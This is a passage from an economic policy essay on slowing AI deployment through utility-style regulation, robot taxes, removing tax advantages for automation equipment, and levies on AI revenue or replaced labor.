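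An alternative is to regulate AI developers like utilities. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes using tools from network and utility regulation, such as a duty to serve customers on equal terms. No federal commission currently has this power over AI. A duty to serve would probably speed deployment, and a guaranteed return on capital would encourage companies to build more data centers. A commission could set the pace of deployment only if it also controlled which models companies could offer and customers couldn't switch to foreign or open-weight models.

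### Taxes on automation

Lehr and Restrepo's case for a temporary tax has had little effect on law. The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017. Around the same time, South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment. Some commentators called this the first robot tax, though it only made a subsidy smaller. In the United States, a 2025 report by Senator Sanders's committee staff proposed a robot tax, but Congress has not passed one.

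Current American tax law encourages automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the tax system took more than 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. If we treat those rates as markups, a firm pays $125 for work worth $100, so it gains from any machine that does the same work for less than about $119 before tax. Firms therefore adopt some machines that they would reject if the rates were equal. In 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which favors machines further. A government that wanted a slower rollout could start by removing these advantages.

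Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3 percent of their revenue from model use. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposals focused on helping people adjust through wage insurance, capital accounts and tax incentives. These measures would support displaced workers without necessarily slowing the technology.

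A percentage tax on AI fees would barely slow AI deployment. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, the decline offsets a 3 percent tax in four days and a 10 percent tax in two weeks. Lehr and Restrepo's tax changes decisions only where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. When a task costs $1 by AI and $100 by hand, a 10 percent tax adds ten cents, which is too little to change anyone's decision.

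The tax would have to depend on the labor replaced, not on the price of the AI, to affect the pace. Replaced labor is difficult to measure because a firm may hire fewer people after adopting AI without dismissing anyone. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Employers would have a strong reason to answer no if answering yes raised their taxes.
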